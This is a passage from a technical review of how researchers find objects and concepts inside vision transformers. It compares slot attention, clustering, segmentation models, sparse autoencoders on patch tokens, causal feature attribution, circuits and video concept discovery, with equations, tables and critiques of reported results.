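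The results depend on which model, and which parts of it, the similarities come from. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) compared patch similarities across many models and found the clearest object structure in those trained with DINO's objective. Models with clearer structure also predicted human reaction times better. In the last layer, all 12 heads contributed about equally. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) sorts the heads of all layers into clusters and gives TokenCut the cluster with the most last-layer heads.

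But good similarity scores on ordinary photographs can come largely from class and proximity. When Sabri and colleagues removed both cues, plain similarity did only slightly better than chance.

### Slots that compete for tokens

Slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds the grouping into a trained module. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, describe its steps. The module starts with K slot vectors, drawn at random from a learned distribution. It computes a key k and a value v from each token, and a query q from each slot. Patch n then divides its attention among the slots:

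Aₙₖ = exp(sₙₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sₙⱼ), where sₙₖ = kₙ · qₖ / √d

Here d is the dimension of the vectors, and the sum runs over all slots j. The weights on each patch therefore add up to 1 across the slots, so a slot can gain weight on a patch only if other slots lose it. In ordinary attention the sum runs over the patches instead, so several queries can concentrate on the same patch without reducing one another's weight on it.

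For example, suppose three slots have scores of 2, 0 and 0 for a patch on a dog. Their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the second slot's score also rises to 2, the first slot's weight falls to 0.47, although its own score hasn't changed.

Each slot then collects a weighted average of the values:

uₖ = Σₙ Aₙₖvₙ / Σₙ Aₙₖ

Dividing by the slot's total weight keeps a small object from producing a weak vector. A small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's previous vector, and the result provides the query for the next round. A slot that started slightly closer to the dog's tokens moves toward them, scores higher on them, and receives more of their weight. Chatzisavvas and colleagues use three rounds and compare the process to a learned, soft version of k-means.

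The model learns to find objects because a decoder has to reconstruct the image from the slots alone, even though none of these steps refers to objects. With only a few slots, reconstruction works best if each slot covers a region whose parts are predictable from one another. Slot attention originally reconstructed pixels, which worked on simple synthetic scenes but poorly on photographs. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* introduced DINOSAUR, which reconstructs DINO's patch tokens instead. Two patches of a dog can differ in colour and still have similar tokens, so reconstructing tokens encourages the model to group them.

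The table gives results that Chatzisavvas and colleagues report for photographs. The measure is mean best overlap (mBO), which is the highest intersection over union between each annotated object and any predicted mask, averaged over objects. The "class" columns treat all objects of one class in an image as a single region. SPOT is a later model that trains a second set of slots on the masks from the first set.

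| Method | VOC, object | VOC, class | COCO, object | COCO, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention on pixels | 24.6 | 24.9 | 17.2 | 19.2 |
| DINOSAUR | 44.0 | 51.2 | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| SPOT | 48.3 | 55.6 | 35.0 | 44.7 |

DINOSAUR and SPOT score 6 to 10 points higher on classes than on objects. This suggests that a slot often covers several objects of the same class, though class regions are also larger and so easier to match.

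Fine-tuning the encoder can reduce this problem. *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2024) trains it together with the slots to produce FT-DINOSAUR. The original DINOv2 tokens grouped mainly by category, while the fine-tuned tokens separated objects of the same category. On COCO, the mBO of k-means clusters of the tokens rose from 24.7 to 28.7. But fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the improved groups no longer describe the original DINOv2.

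### Whether segmentation models have overtaken slots

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that segmentation models have largely solved the problem of separating objects, and that slot researchers should turn to studying what object representations are useful for. They compared slot models with segmentation models on MOVi-C and MOVi-E, synthetic scenes of scanned household objects. The best slot model, FT-DINOSAUR, scored 44.2 mBO on MOVi-C and 29.9 on the more crowded MOVi-E. SAM scored 73.5 and 69.7, and HQES, a segmentation model trained on only 151,000 images, scored 65.4 and 63.8. Of these three models, only FT-DINOSAUR had trained on MOVi scenes.

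They also tested whether masks help classification when the background is misleading. Their method, OCCAM, cuts out each masked object, places it on a grey background, and runs the image encoder on the result. It then picks the cut-out that shows the main object and classifies it. On Waterbirds, which pairs birds with unusual backgrounds, CLIP's accuracy on its worst group of images rose from 83.6% to 92.1% with masks from FT-DINOSAUR and to 96.0% with masks from HQES.

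However, those gains depend on using the true label to pick the cut-out. Rubinstein and colleagues present this as a way to measure the masks' quality, not as a usable method. When they picked the cut-out without the label, HQES masks gave 86.8% on Waterbirds. On ImageNet-9, another test with swapped backgrounds, the masks gave 88.6%, worse than the 91.9% CLIP reached on the whole image.

One objection is that the comparison is uneven, because HQES learned from masks that people drew, while slots learn without any. Rubinstein and colleagues answer that there is no good reason to insist on unsupervised learning when supervision is available. Their answer is convincing if the aim is an accurate outline, but less so if the aim is to find out what structure an encoder developed by itself, since SAM would produce the same outline whichever encoder one studied.

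A further drawback of OCCAM for interpretability is that it runs the encoder again on each cut-out, so its vectors aren't the ones the model computed when it processed the whole scene. To study the whole-scene vectors, a researcher has to apply the mask to the tokens from the original run, which also contain some information from elsewhere in the scene.

Others argue that slots make some tasks easier. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about synthetic scenes and tested them on combinations of properties absent from training, such as a familiar shape in a new material. On one set of scenes, CLEVRTex, a small question-answering model did 5.6 to 12.3 points better with seven DINOSAUR slots than with DINOv2's 256 tokens. With a larger model, slots ranged from 2.9 points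 worse to 3.0 points better. On the other two sets, the gains were small, and the full set of tokens sometimes did better.

With seven k-means centres in place of the slots, the small model's accuracy on the easiest version of CLEVRTex was 16.5 points lower than with the full tokens, so the slots' advantage doesn't come merely from having fewer vectors. But Kapl and colleagues trained the slots on the same kind of scenes, and k-means had no such training. They also didn't test vectors pooled with SAM masks, so their results support using slots over full tokens but don't show whether slots are better than segmentation models.

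Singh and colleagues partly agree with Rubinstein and colleagues. They built VLMs that receive slots in place of image tokens. With a small language model, the VLM answered 57.8% of questions in the GQA dataset correctly when it received DINOv2's 196 tokens, 53.2% when it received seven slots from a DINOv2 version of DINOSAUR, and 38.2% when random noise replaced the image. Of four models compared, FT-DINOSAUR had the best COCO masks but the lowest accuracy on general questions. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but this result shows that an mBO score can't replace a test of what the slots contain.

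Segmentation models are the better choice for outlining objects. Slots are still useful for getting a compact representation or for studying which groups an encoder's features support.

### Number, size and typical errors

Each method works only if certain things are true of the image.

| Method | Number of objects | Size and shape | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside masks | any number | at least a few patches | whole objects where the model may represent parts, or the reverse |
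| TokenCut | one | one connected region, with fewer strong edges than the background | similar neighbours merged, half of an occluded object lost |
| k-means | K groups in every image | no explicit limit, but large, varied regions tend to take several centres | twins merged, groups by texture |
| Slots | at most K | no explicit limit | large objects split, objects merged when slots run out |

Researchers usually set the number of slots, K, to suit the dataset. Chatzisavvas and colleagues use 7 slots for VOC, 8 for COCO, 12 for MOVi-C and 25 for MOVi-E. A MOVi-C scene can contain as few as three objects, which leaves nine slots to divide up the background or share the objects.

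They try to fix this by merging slots that attend to the same patches. They measure the overlap between two slots with attention weights pₙ and qₙ as

Σ pₙqₙ / Σ (pₙ + qₙ − pₙqₙ)

and merge the pair with the largest overlap until none exceeds a threshold. This raised DINOSAUR's object score on VOC from 44.0 to 46.0 when they applied it to a trained model, and to 47.8 when they used it during training. The formula has a blind spot, though. If two slots share every patch of a bus equally, their overlap is 0.25/0.75, or one third. If one takes the front and the other the rear, their overlap is zero, and merging leaves the bus in two pieces.

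Clustering by similarity tends to make the opposite error with identical objects, grouping them together because their content is nearly the same. This is especially likely in late layers, where the IsSameObject probe also linked all the red cars. If the objects don't touch in the image, requiring each group to be connected separates them, but it also splits occluded objects.

Groups can also follow surface appearance. Li and colleagues cite evidence that self-attention tends to group patches by low-level features, such as colour, and doesn't reliably group them by object. Mehrani and Tsotsos defended this view in 2023. A method with this weakness might group a green jacket with the grass behind it and separate a car's tyres from its body. A researcher can check for this by running the same clustering on the patches' raw colours. If the colour groups match the objects about as well as the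 token groups do, the model's tokens have added little.

Common scores can be the same whether a method merges two objects or splits one. If one mask covers two adjacent twins of equal size, its overlap with each is 50%. If two masks each cover half of a bus, the best overlap is also 50%. The mean best overlap (mBO) is therefore the same in both cases, although a researcher using these masks would have too many tokens for one twin and too few for the bus.

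Another common score, the foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI), measures how well two groupings agree on the pixels of annotated objects. Chatzisavvas and colleagues leave it out of their main results because it favours groupings with too few, overly large groups. Merging slots raised it from 32.24 to 64.11 on MOVi-E, an increase they consider misleading. It is more informative to count the objects that share their best mask with another object and those that are split among several masks.

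### Groups that the model uses

K-means returns K groups for any set of vectors, including noise. If the groups match the annotated objects, the tokens contain enough information to recover those objects, but the clustering algorithm did the grouping. In an ordinary vision transformer, no later layer receives the clusters, so they can be accurate without playing any part in how the model works.

Slots come closer to a grouping that a model uses, because the decoder or language model after them gets image information only from them. But that model may not use one slot per object. Singh and colleagues tested this in their VLMs by measuring how sensitive each answer was to each slot. For each question, they took as many of the most influential slots as there were relevant objects, then compared the slots' masks with those objects.

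With SPOT's slots, the VLM answered 64.1% of these questions correctly. A score that multiplies correctness by the overlap of the slots' masks with the relevant objects was 38.5%, but it fell to 12.8% when only the most influential slots counted. Dividing by the accuracy gives the average overlap for correctly answered questions, which is about 60% in the first case and 20% in the second. The model therefore often had a good mask for the object but seemed to rely on other slots. The gap matters more than the exact figures, because sensitivity is only a rough guide to what a network uses.

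Editing gives more direct evidence. Chatzisavvas and colleagues removed objects from images by deleting slots in SlotDiffusion, a model that generates an image from its slots. In their examples, a mask made one slot look like the complete object, but deleting that slot left parts of the object behind because other slots also held information about it. After they merged overlapping slots, the whole object disappeared.

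## Learning a dictionary of features from single tokens

Clustering and slots group an image's tokens without explaining what the tokens in each group represent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of features from individual tokens, and researchers then look for a feature that is active all over an object. Some objects have such a feature, while others are covered by several features, each active on only part of the object. Sometimes a feature is active in one place because of something elsewhere in the image.

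### Training on patch tokens

Researchers train an SAE on token vectors from one layer of a frozen model. For example, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, used 500 million patch tokens for each layer of CLIP. For a token vector h, the encoder computes one strength per feature:

z = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b))

Wₑ is a learned matrix with one row per feature, b is a learned vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then reconstructs the token:

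ĥ = W_d z + b

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a sum of directions weighted by their strengths. Training minimises this loss, averaged over all tokens:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths times a constant λ, and it pushes most strengths to zero. Without the second term, the network could use thousands of features for every token, and individual features would be unlikely to have a specific meaning.

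Many recent SAEs limit the number of active features directly instead of using the penalty. TopK keeps only the k largest strengths for each token. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest across a batch of n tokens, so a detailed patch can use more features than a patch of sky. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained BatchTopK dictionaries for CLIP with an average of 30 active features per token. Their dictionary for the base model has 24,576 entries, 32 times the width of the model's token vectors.

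Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on tokens from a base-size DINOv2 model, which turns each image into 256 patch tokens, a class token and four register tokens. They allowed only eight active features per token. Ordinary SAEs can learn different features each time they are trained, so to make the results more stable, the researchers required every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations. The dictionary explained over 88% of the variance in the tokens. It has no features for anything the model represents in the unexplained variance, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent something.

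Researchers show where a feature is active by plotting its strength on each patch token as a heat map, as they do with the logit lens. For this DINOv2 model, the map is 16 × 16.

### What shuffling leaves unchanged

The loss is a sum with one term per token, and no term depends on where its token came from. If a researcher shuffled all the tokens from a million photographs, so that the tokens of one dog ended up in hundreds of different images, the total loss of any dictionary would stay the same, and so would the best dictionary. BatchTopK links the tokens in a batch, but only through a shared limit on the number of active features, which ignores the tokens' positions.

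Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, prove this for shuffling within an image. If H holds the tokens, Z their feature strengths, D the dictionary and P any reordering, then

L(PZ, D; PH) = L(Z, D; H)

They connect this to a statistical reading of SAEs, in which training estimates the most probable feature strengths, assuming that each token's features are independent of every other token's. This assumption is clearly wrong for photographs, where a patch next to one showing a dog is likely to show the dog too.

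Some training procedures rarely use two tokens from the same object. Ro and colleagues drew four random patch tokens from each image. If an object covers 20 of an image's 196 patches, the chance that at least two of the four lie on it is about 5%.

Nothing in the loss therefore favours using one feature for a whole object, and the sparsity penalty can favour splitting it. Suppose a token on a dog's ear is d + e and one on its back is d + f, where d stands for "dog", e for "ear" and f for "back", all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Two dictionaries reconstruct both tokens perfectly:

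| Dictionary | Strengths on each token | Penalty per token |
|---|---|---|
| "dog", "ear", "back" | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| "dog's ear", "dog's back" | √2 | 1.41λ |

The second dictionary has the lower loss, although neither of its features covers the dog. Limiting the dictionary's size instead favors separate features for animals and parts. Fifty animals with 20 parts each would need 1,000 combined entries but only 70 separate ones, so a small dictionary has to reuse "dog" across parts, while a large one can hold the combinations.

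Mencattini and colleagues describe the result in DINOv2, where feature maps have holes inside the object and neighbouring patches of one region use different features. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports a similar problem in VLMs, where a single concept often covers disconnected regions. Both propose changes to the training loss that link the features of neighbouring or similar tokens.

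### Why object-wide features can still appear

Features need not be fragmented, although the argument is right about the loss. Shuffling happens after the vision transformer has processed the whole image, and by then attention may have added the same "dog" direction to every token on the dog. An SAE can learn that direction from scattered tokens, and when a researcher puts the tokens back in order, the feature will cover the dog.

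Khajuria and colleagues' probing results suggest that this often happens for familiar categories, since a probe could identify an object from one random token almost as well as from the average of all its tokens. SAEs also find such features. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports features for colours and simple textures in the early layers of a large CLIP model, objects in the middle layers and whole scenes near the end. Its case studies use layer 18 of 24 because the features there matched objects well.

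*SALVE* (2025) found class-specific features in a ViT, including one for churches and one for springer spaniels. The saliency maps for these features highlighted the whole building and the whole dog. However, a saliency map shows which parts of the image influence a feature, and these can differ from the tokens on which the feature is active.

A Matryoshka SAE encourages broad features without linking tokens. It requires a small set of entries, for example the first few hundred, to reconstruct each token on its own. A larger set that includes those entries must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. *CFM* (2026) explains that this encourages the first entries to capture coarse content and the later ones to add detail. In the dog example, "dog" would be a good early entry because it helps reconstruct both tokens.

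An SAE of this kind computes each feature from a single token, so it cannot recover a concept that spans several tokens. For example, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a first-layer feature for L-shaped corners that activates when a corner fits inside one patch but does not activate when the same corner is split across several.

The shuffling argument therefore matters most in early layers and for concepts that stay spread over several tokens. In later layers, the dictionary's size and sparsity budget may matter just as much.

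### Features off the object and along its border

Fel and colleagues ranked the features in their DINOv2 dictionary by how much each contributes to a task. They multiplied a feature's average strength by the weight that the task's output layer gives to its direction. For many ImageNet classes, the top features included one that was active on the object and another, which they call an "Elsewhere" concept, that was active almost everywhere except on the object.

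An Elsewhere feature for rabbits looks like a background detector on a heat map. Fel and colleagues tested this by masking parts of the image. Masking the rabbit made the feature disappear, even though it had been active only on the tokens around the rabbit. They interpret the feature as a kind of negation, meaning that there is a rabbit in the image but not in this patch.

Fel and colleagues are more cautious in the version published in 2026, where they call the evidence suggestive and mention another reading, that evidence for the class is spread over tokens outside the object. This simpler reading seems at least as likely. Attention copies information about an object into the background, and a background token that contains some "rabbit" information differs from a token on the rabbit itself. With only eight features per token, an SAE could give these two kinds of token separate entries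 even if the model never computes a negation.

For segmentation on ADE20K, the 50 most important features were all active along outlines, such as the edges of animal ears or towers. A dictionary can therefore hold useful information about an object's extent without a feature that is active across the whole object. Three other features were active throughout the dataset and encoded whether a token was at the left, right or bottom of the image.

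### Regions instead of directions

SAEs assume that a concept is a direction, and that a token has more of the concept the further it lies along that direction. They also work best if the directions are nearly at right angles. Fel and colleagues found that many of their dictionary's directions were more alike than random ones would be. Some pairs were almost opposite, such as the directions for white and black shirts.

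They propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis as an alternative. In this view, a model has sets of landmarks called archetypes, such as one set for animals, one for colours and one for textures. A token takes a weighted average within each of a few sets and adds the results:

x = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1 for each set i

Here aᵢⱼ is archetype j in set i. A token on a rabbit might be mostly "rabbit" within the animal set, plus "brown" from the colours and "fluffy" from the textures. The weighted averages of the archetypes in one set fill a region with those archetypes at its corners, and adding the regions for different sets gives a Minkowski sum. A concept is then a corner or part of a region, so a token can reach "rabbit" but can't become endlessly more rabbit-like.

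The theoretical support comes from how attention works. Each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors and the layer adds these outputs together, which matches the formula. But the value vectors change from image to image, so the argument doesn't show that a model has a fixed set of archetypes that would serve as concepts across images.

Fel and colleagues also report three observations that fit the hypothesis. A straight line between two tokens soon left the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. Archetypes tended to be active in groups. Ten archetypes per image reconstructed the tokens at least as well as the SAE did, but the comparison is uneven because the archetypes came from the image being reconstructed, while the SAE's entries were shared across all images. Fel and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say other geometries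 could produce the same patterns.

If the hypothesis is right, an SAE may need several directions to cover one curved or many-sided region, which would be another way objects get fragmented. Better training on the same activations might not solve this, because one layer's activations generally allow many different decompositions into regions, as Fel and colleagues show. They suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow down the possible decompositions.

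### Where a feature is active and what causes it

Elsewhere features show that a heat map can highlight the wrong part of an image. Han and colleagues developed Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE) to find the patches that activate a feature. They trace the feature's strength on one token backward through the SAE encoder and the transformer. At each step, an attribution method called AttnLRP divides the strength among the inputs that contributed to it. This gives a score for every patch of the original image, and they call the full set of scores the feature's effective receptive field.

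Han and colleagues give the example of a CLIP feature they named "Despair". It was strongest on a patch of background floor, but the attribution scores pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They say the feature is active only when the pills appear together with a frowning face. Another feature seemed to detect open mouths but also depended on the eyes and nose.

They tested the attribution scores by adding patches from the original image to a blank one, starting with the highest-scoring. The feature recovered faster this way than when they started with the patches where it had been most active. This held across layers, and attribution helped slightly even for features that were active in the right place. The test shows which patches are enough to restore a feature on a blank background, but not that each patch was necessary in the full photograph.

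Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand. Before layer 9, they found few features whose strongest patches didn't match their causes, and those few were active only on the class token. The share of these mismatched features peaked at about 14% at layer 22.

The 14% figure is rough, because it represents about 14 features and the inspection involved subjective judgement. The first 100 features may also be unrepresentative. Han and colleagues used a Matryoshka SAE, whose first entries tend to capture coarse, high-level content, and this content may be more likely to depend on distant patches. If so, the share across the whole dictionary would be lower.

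### Named concepts in two kinds of network

One way to avoid unexplained features is to choose the concepts in advance. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called language-anchored decomposition. A language model first suggests 25 visual concepts for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. To locate them, the method draws a small red circle at each point of a grid on the image and uses CLIP to compare each marked image with each concept's name.

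The similarities form a table S, with one row per location and one column per concept. The method keeps S fixed and learns only the matrix W that best reconstructs the classifier's activations A:

A ≈ S Wᵀ, with W ≥ 0

Each column of W is the direction for one named concept. For a new image, the method keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative strengths that best reconstruct the activations at each location. These strengths give the final concept maps, so the maps depend on the classifier's activations as well as on CLIP.

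In convolutional networks, the maps usually matched the named parts. The deletion score measures how much removing the top concepts harms the prediction. For ResNet34 on 500 ImageNet classes, it was 0.902 when Akash and colleagues took S from CLIP and 0.507 when they learned S from the activations.

They then applied the method to the patch tokens of ViT-B/16. "Yellow peel" still matched the banana, but most part names no longer matched their parts. "Large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline, and "cold blooded" covered the rock and water around a crocodile. The deletion score was 0.02, while predictions from the reconstructed tokens agreed with the original predictions 98% of the time.

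Neither number is strong evidence of the decomposition's quality. The ViT's classifier uses the class token, which Akash and colleagues left unchanged, and the altered patches had only one remaining layer in which to affect it. The researchers make this point about the deletion score, but it applies equally to the 98%, since the prediction would probably stay the same even if the reconstruction were poor.

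The diffuse maps are better evidence that the method doesn't transfer. Akash and colleagues attribute them to attention, which mixes information across the image, and to the role of the class token. The non-negativity rule may also contribute. ResNet34's final activations are never negative, so a non-negative W suits them, but a ViT's tokens contain negative numbers that such a decomposition can't reproduce. The result doesn't show that part concepts are diffuse in ViTs generally. SAEs don't have the non-negativity restriction, because their decoder directions can contain negative numbers.

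### How features build on one another

The residual replacement model connects SAE features across layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trains a TopK SAE on the residual stream at each layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers labelled about 6,600 features by hand. Colours and lines were common in early layers, and objects and their parts in later ones. One feature in an early-middle layer responded to the foreheads of many different animals.

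In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found SAE features easier to interpret than individual neurons at every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some responded to the narrow space between two objects or to vanishing points, which are difficult to recognise from a few highlighted patches.

To trace a prediction, the method estimates how much a feature u affects the output m through a feature d in the next layer:

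I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

Here u′ is the feature's median strength across the dataset, and m is the score of the target class minus the average score of all classes. The method builds a circuit by selecting the last-layer features that most influence m, then the features in the layer before that most influence the selected ones, and so on back to the first layer.

For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contained features for green in layers 0 to 5, round shapes from layer 6 and round fruit by layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appeared at layer 9. Another circuit combined position features into a feature for the left side of an object. It also needed an "error" component, which holds whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the dictionary had missed part of the computation.

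The researchers tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images. Faithfulness is the share of the class score that remains when only the circuit is active, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Neurons, same selection method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

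The evidence for the connections inside the circuits is weaker. Removing a circuit's features at one layer reduced the selected features in later layers by about 54% on average, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits.

The method averages each feature over all tokens, which makes the circuits small enough to read but discards the features' locations. A photograph of a green ball on a red cloth and one of a red ball on a green cloth could give similar averages for "green", "red" and "round". The circuit shows which features contribute to "Granny Smith", but not whether the greenness and roundness came from the same object.

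Circuits can still show when a classifier relies on a misleading cue. The circuit for "freight car" included features for containers and wheels, but also one for graffiti, because many freight cars in ImageNet have graffiti on them. The researchers removed such misleading features for seven classes. The score for separating true examples from images with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

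### Checking that a feature means the object

A feature that is active on dogs in its top images may represent fur, lawns or the centre of the frame. Editing the image can show which. The table shows what to expect from a simple feature of each type.

| The feature represents | Object removed | Object on a plain background | Object moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| the object | disappears | stays on the object | moves with it |
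| its texture | disappears, unless the background shares the texture | stays on the textured parts | moves with it |
| the background | stays | disappears | stays in the background |
| "Elsewhere" | disappears | may appear around the object | surrounds the new position |
| a position | stays | stays | stays where it was |

A feature that represents texture gives nearly the same results as one that represents the object, so a further test is needed to distinguish them. For a dog feature, one option is to show fur without a dog, such as a fur rug. Another is to shuffle the patches inside the dog's outline, which keeps the fur but breaks up the shape. If the feature is just as strong in both cases, it probably represents fur. A drawing or statue of a dog tests the reverse, since it has the shape without the fur.

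Edits can also change a feature by making the image look unnatural. Removing an object leaves a hole, and filling that hole with grey may change the feature even if the feature doesn't depend on the object. It helps to fill the hole in several ways and to cut a hole of the same size elsewhere as a control.

To check whether a feature depends on position, researchers can average its map over many unrelated images. Fel and colleagues use the entropy of this average map to measure how evenly it is spread. Entropy is low for features confined to a few tokens, but it can miss broader position features. A feature spread evenly over all 256 patches has an entropy of 8 bits, and one spread evenly over only the left half still has 7, so it is worth looking at the average map as well.

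Ro and colleagues test position and context together. They take two crops of the same image, shifted by one patch in each direction, so that most patches contain identical pixels but have different positions and slightly different surroundings. They then compare a feature's two maps over the shared patches using the earth mover's distance (the least movement needed to turn one map into the other). Their Contextual Dependency Score is this distance divided by the length of the shared grid's diagonal, averaged over the five images where the feature is strongest.

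Most features had low scores, meaning they stayed on the same content, while smaller groups had high scores. A high score is a good reason not to treat a feature's location as an object's location. But a low score doesn't distinguish a feature for a dog from one for its fur, because a one-patch shift moves both the dog and the fur in the same way.

A feature that passes these tests may still cover only part of the object. With an annotated mask, researchers can compute the share of the object's tokens on which the feature is active, and the share of the feature's active tokens that lie on the object. Suppose a dog covers 40 tokens and a feature is active on only 12 tokens, all of them on the dog. The second share is 100%, but the first is only 30%. If the 12 tokens always lie on the head, the feature probably represents heads. If they vary between photographs and similar features are active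 on the rest of the dog, "dog" is probably split across several dictionary entries, which researchers need to study together.

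## Finding concepts in units larger than a token

An SAE that learns from one token at a time can split "dog" across several features. Researchers can try to avoid this by first grouping tokens, which may be done by region of an image or video, and then looking for concepts among the groups. They can also use a position where the model has already gathered information about an object, or keep the tokens separate but train the SAE to use the same features across a group. The result always depends on the grouping, because a group that contains a dog and half a sofa can produce a concept that mixes the two.

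### Segments and crops

The use of regions goes back to work on convolutional networks. In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector, a direction in a network's activations that separates user-supplied examples of a concept from other images. Ghorbani and colleagues automated the choice of examples in 2019 with ACE, which cuts images into superpixels (small regions of similar colour) and clusters them by the network's activations. One cluster might contain wheels from many photographs of cars.

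CRAFT (2023) uses crops of the images instead of superpixels. According to Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, it decomposes the crops' activations by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF):

A ≈ WC, with W ≥ 0 and C ≥ 0

Matrix A has one row per crop, C has one row per concept, and the entries of W measure how strongly each concept is present in each crop. A crop can therefore contain several concepts, whereas ordinary clustering assigns each segment to only one.

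Kowal, Dave and colleagues point out in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* that regions drawn from pixels may not match the information a model encodes. Like OCCAM's cut-outs, crops also produce tokens that differ from the ones a transformer computes for the whole image.

Elisha and colleagues add that ACE's generic segments can mix several features. Their method starts from named attributes of a class, such as "floppy ears", and uses a segmentation model to outline each one. It keeps attributes that appear often enough in images of the class and cover enough of the object. The vector for a concept is then

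v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average activation over regions that show the concept and μ⁻ is the average over regions that show other concepts. The subtraction removes what the regions have in common. For example, if both averages contain a general "dog" component, the vector for "floppy ears" will contain little of it. But this method can find only concepts that have a name and that the segmentation model can outline.

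### Regions followed through video

Kowal and colleagues propose Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), which forms regions from the model's own features. They call these regions tubelets. A video transformer's tokens lie in a grid with time as a third dimension, so a tubelet can follow an object from frame to frame.

For each video, VTCD takes the keys from one attention head. SLIC, a variant of k-means, groups tokens with similar keys while keeping each group connected and fairly compact. Each group is a tubelet, represented by one vector, the average of its keys.

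Occlusion may be easier to handle in video than in a single image, because tokens can be connected across frames. If a pole splits a bus in one frame, the two halves aren't connected within that frame, but both can connect to the whole bus in the previous frame.

VTCD then looks for concepts that recur among the tubelets of all the videos. Ordinary NMF can't handle a transformer's negative activations, so VTCD uses a variant called convex NMF:

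minimise ‖T − TGC‖², with G ≥ 0 and C ≥ 0

T has one row per tubelet, and C has one row per concept. The product TG links tubelets to concepts, and each of its columns must be a weighted average of T's columns. Kowal and colleagues repeat the procedure for every head and layer, using 30 videos in each experiment.

Kowal and colleagues measure a concept's importance by removing large random sets of concepts across all layers and heads, thousands of times, and averaging the drop in performance over the sets that include it. Removing only one concept's tokens often has little effect on a transformer's performance, perhaps because other heads hold similar information, so they remove many concepts at once.

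For example, suppose two heads both track a mug, and removing both mug concepts lowers accuracy by 40 points but removing either one alone has no effect. If each random set of removed concepts contains half of all concepts, then half of the sets that include the first mug concept also include the second, so the average drop is 20 points. An irrelevant concept still gets a score of 10 points, because a quarter of its sets include both mug concepts. The scores are therefore useful for ranking concepts but don't measure each one's separate effect.

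Kowal and colleagues compared tubelets with random crops on two models, one that tracks hidden objects (TCOW) and one that classifies actions (VideoMAE). They removed concepts from most to least important, which should make performance fall quickly if the concepts and their ranking are right. With the same method for scoring importance, tubelets had a summary score of 0.102 in TCOW and 0.094 in VideoMAE, compared with 0.166 and 0.157 for crops (lower is better). When they removed the least important concepts first, tubelets had a much smaller advantage, scoring 0.625 in VideoMAE compared with 0.607 for crops (higher is better).

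In TCOW, the most important concept was in layer 5 and covered the target object and others with a similar appearance and position. The second most important, in layer 9, followed the target through the whole video. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the model first identifies possible distractors and then uses that information to track the right object. This is plausible, but they inferred it from where the concepts appear and didn't test whether layer 9 depends on the layer 5 concept.

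For videos of someone dropping one thing into another, VideoMAE's top concept covered the object until it fell, and then both the object and the container. The next concept was a ring covering the container but not the object inside it. VTCD's clustering assigns each token to only one region per head, but different heads can divide the same tokens differently, so VTCD can represent overlapping things separately.

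Kowal and colleagues also used the rankings to prune VideoMAE. On six classes of videos that show spills, removing the least important third of the model's heads raised accuracy from 37.1% to 41.4% and cut computation by about a third. The removed heads may still matter for other actions.

They also looked for concepts shared by four models with different training. Overlap here is the number of tokens that a concept covers in all four models, divided by the number it covers in at least one. They found 40 shared concepts with an average overlap of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all possible combinations. This comparison overstates the agreement because the search kept only combinations above 15%. Still, four-way overlap is a strict measure, and some of the matches clearly tracked objects.

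In another test, Kowal and colleagues used training videos with outlined objects to choose the concepts that best matched those objects. On new videos from DAVIS'16, a benchmark for outlining objects, these concepts had an average overlap of 43% to 46% with the correct outlines. Prompting the Segment Anything model with points inside the concepts' regions raised the overlap to between 67% and 68%, so much of the initial error probably came from the coarse token grid.

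### The position where a model names an object

An object in an image has no last token where researchers can expect to find its parts combined, but a caption can provide a similar position. To write "dog", a vision-language model has to move information from the image tokens to the position where it predicts that word. Parekh and colleagues study the vectors at this position.

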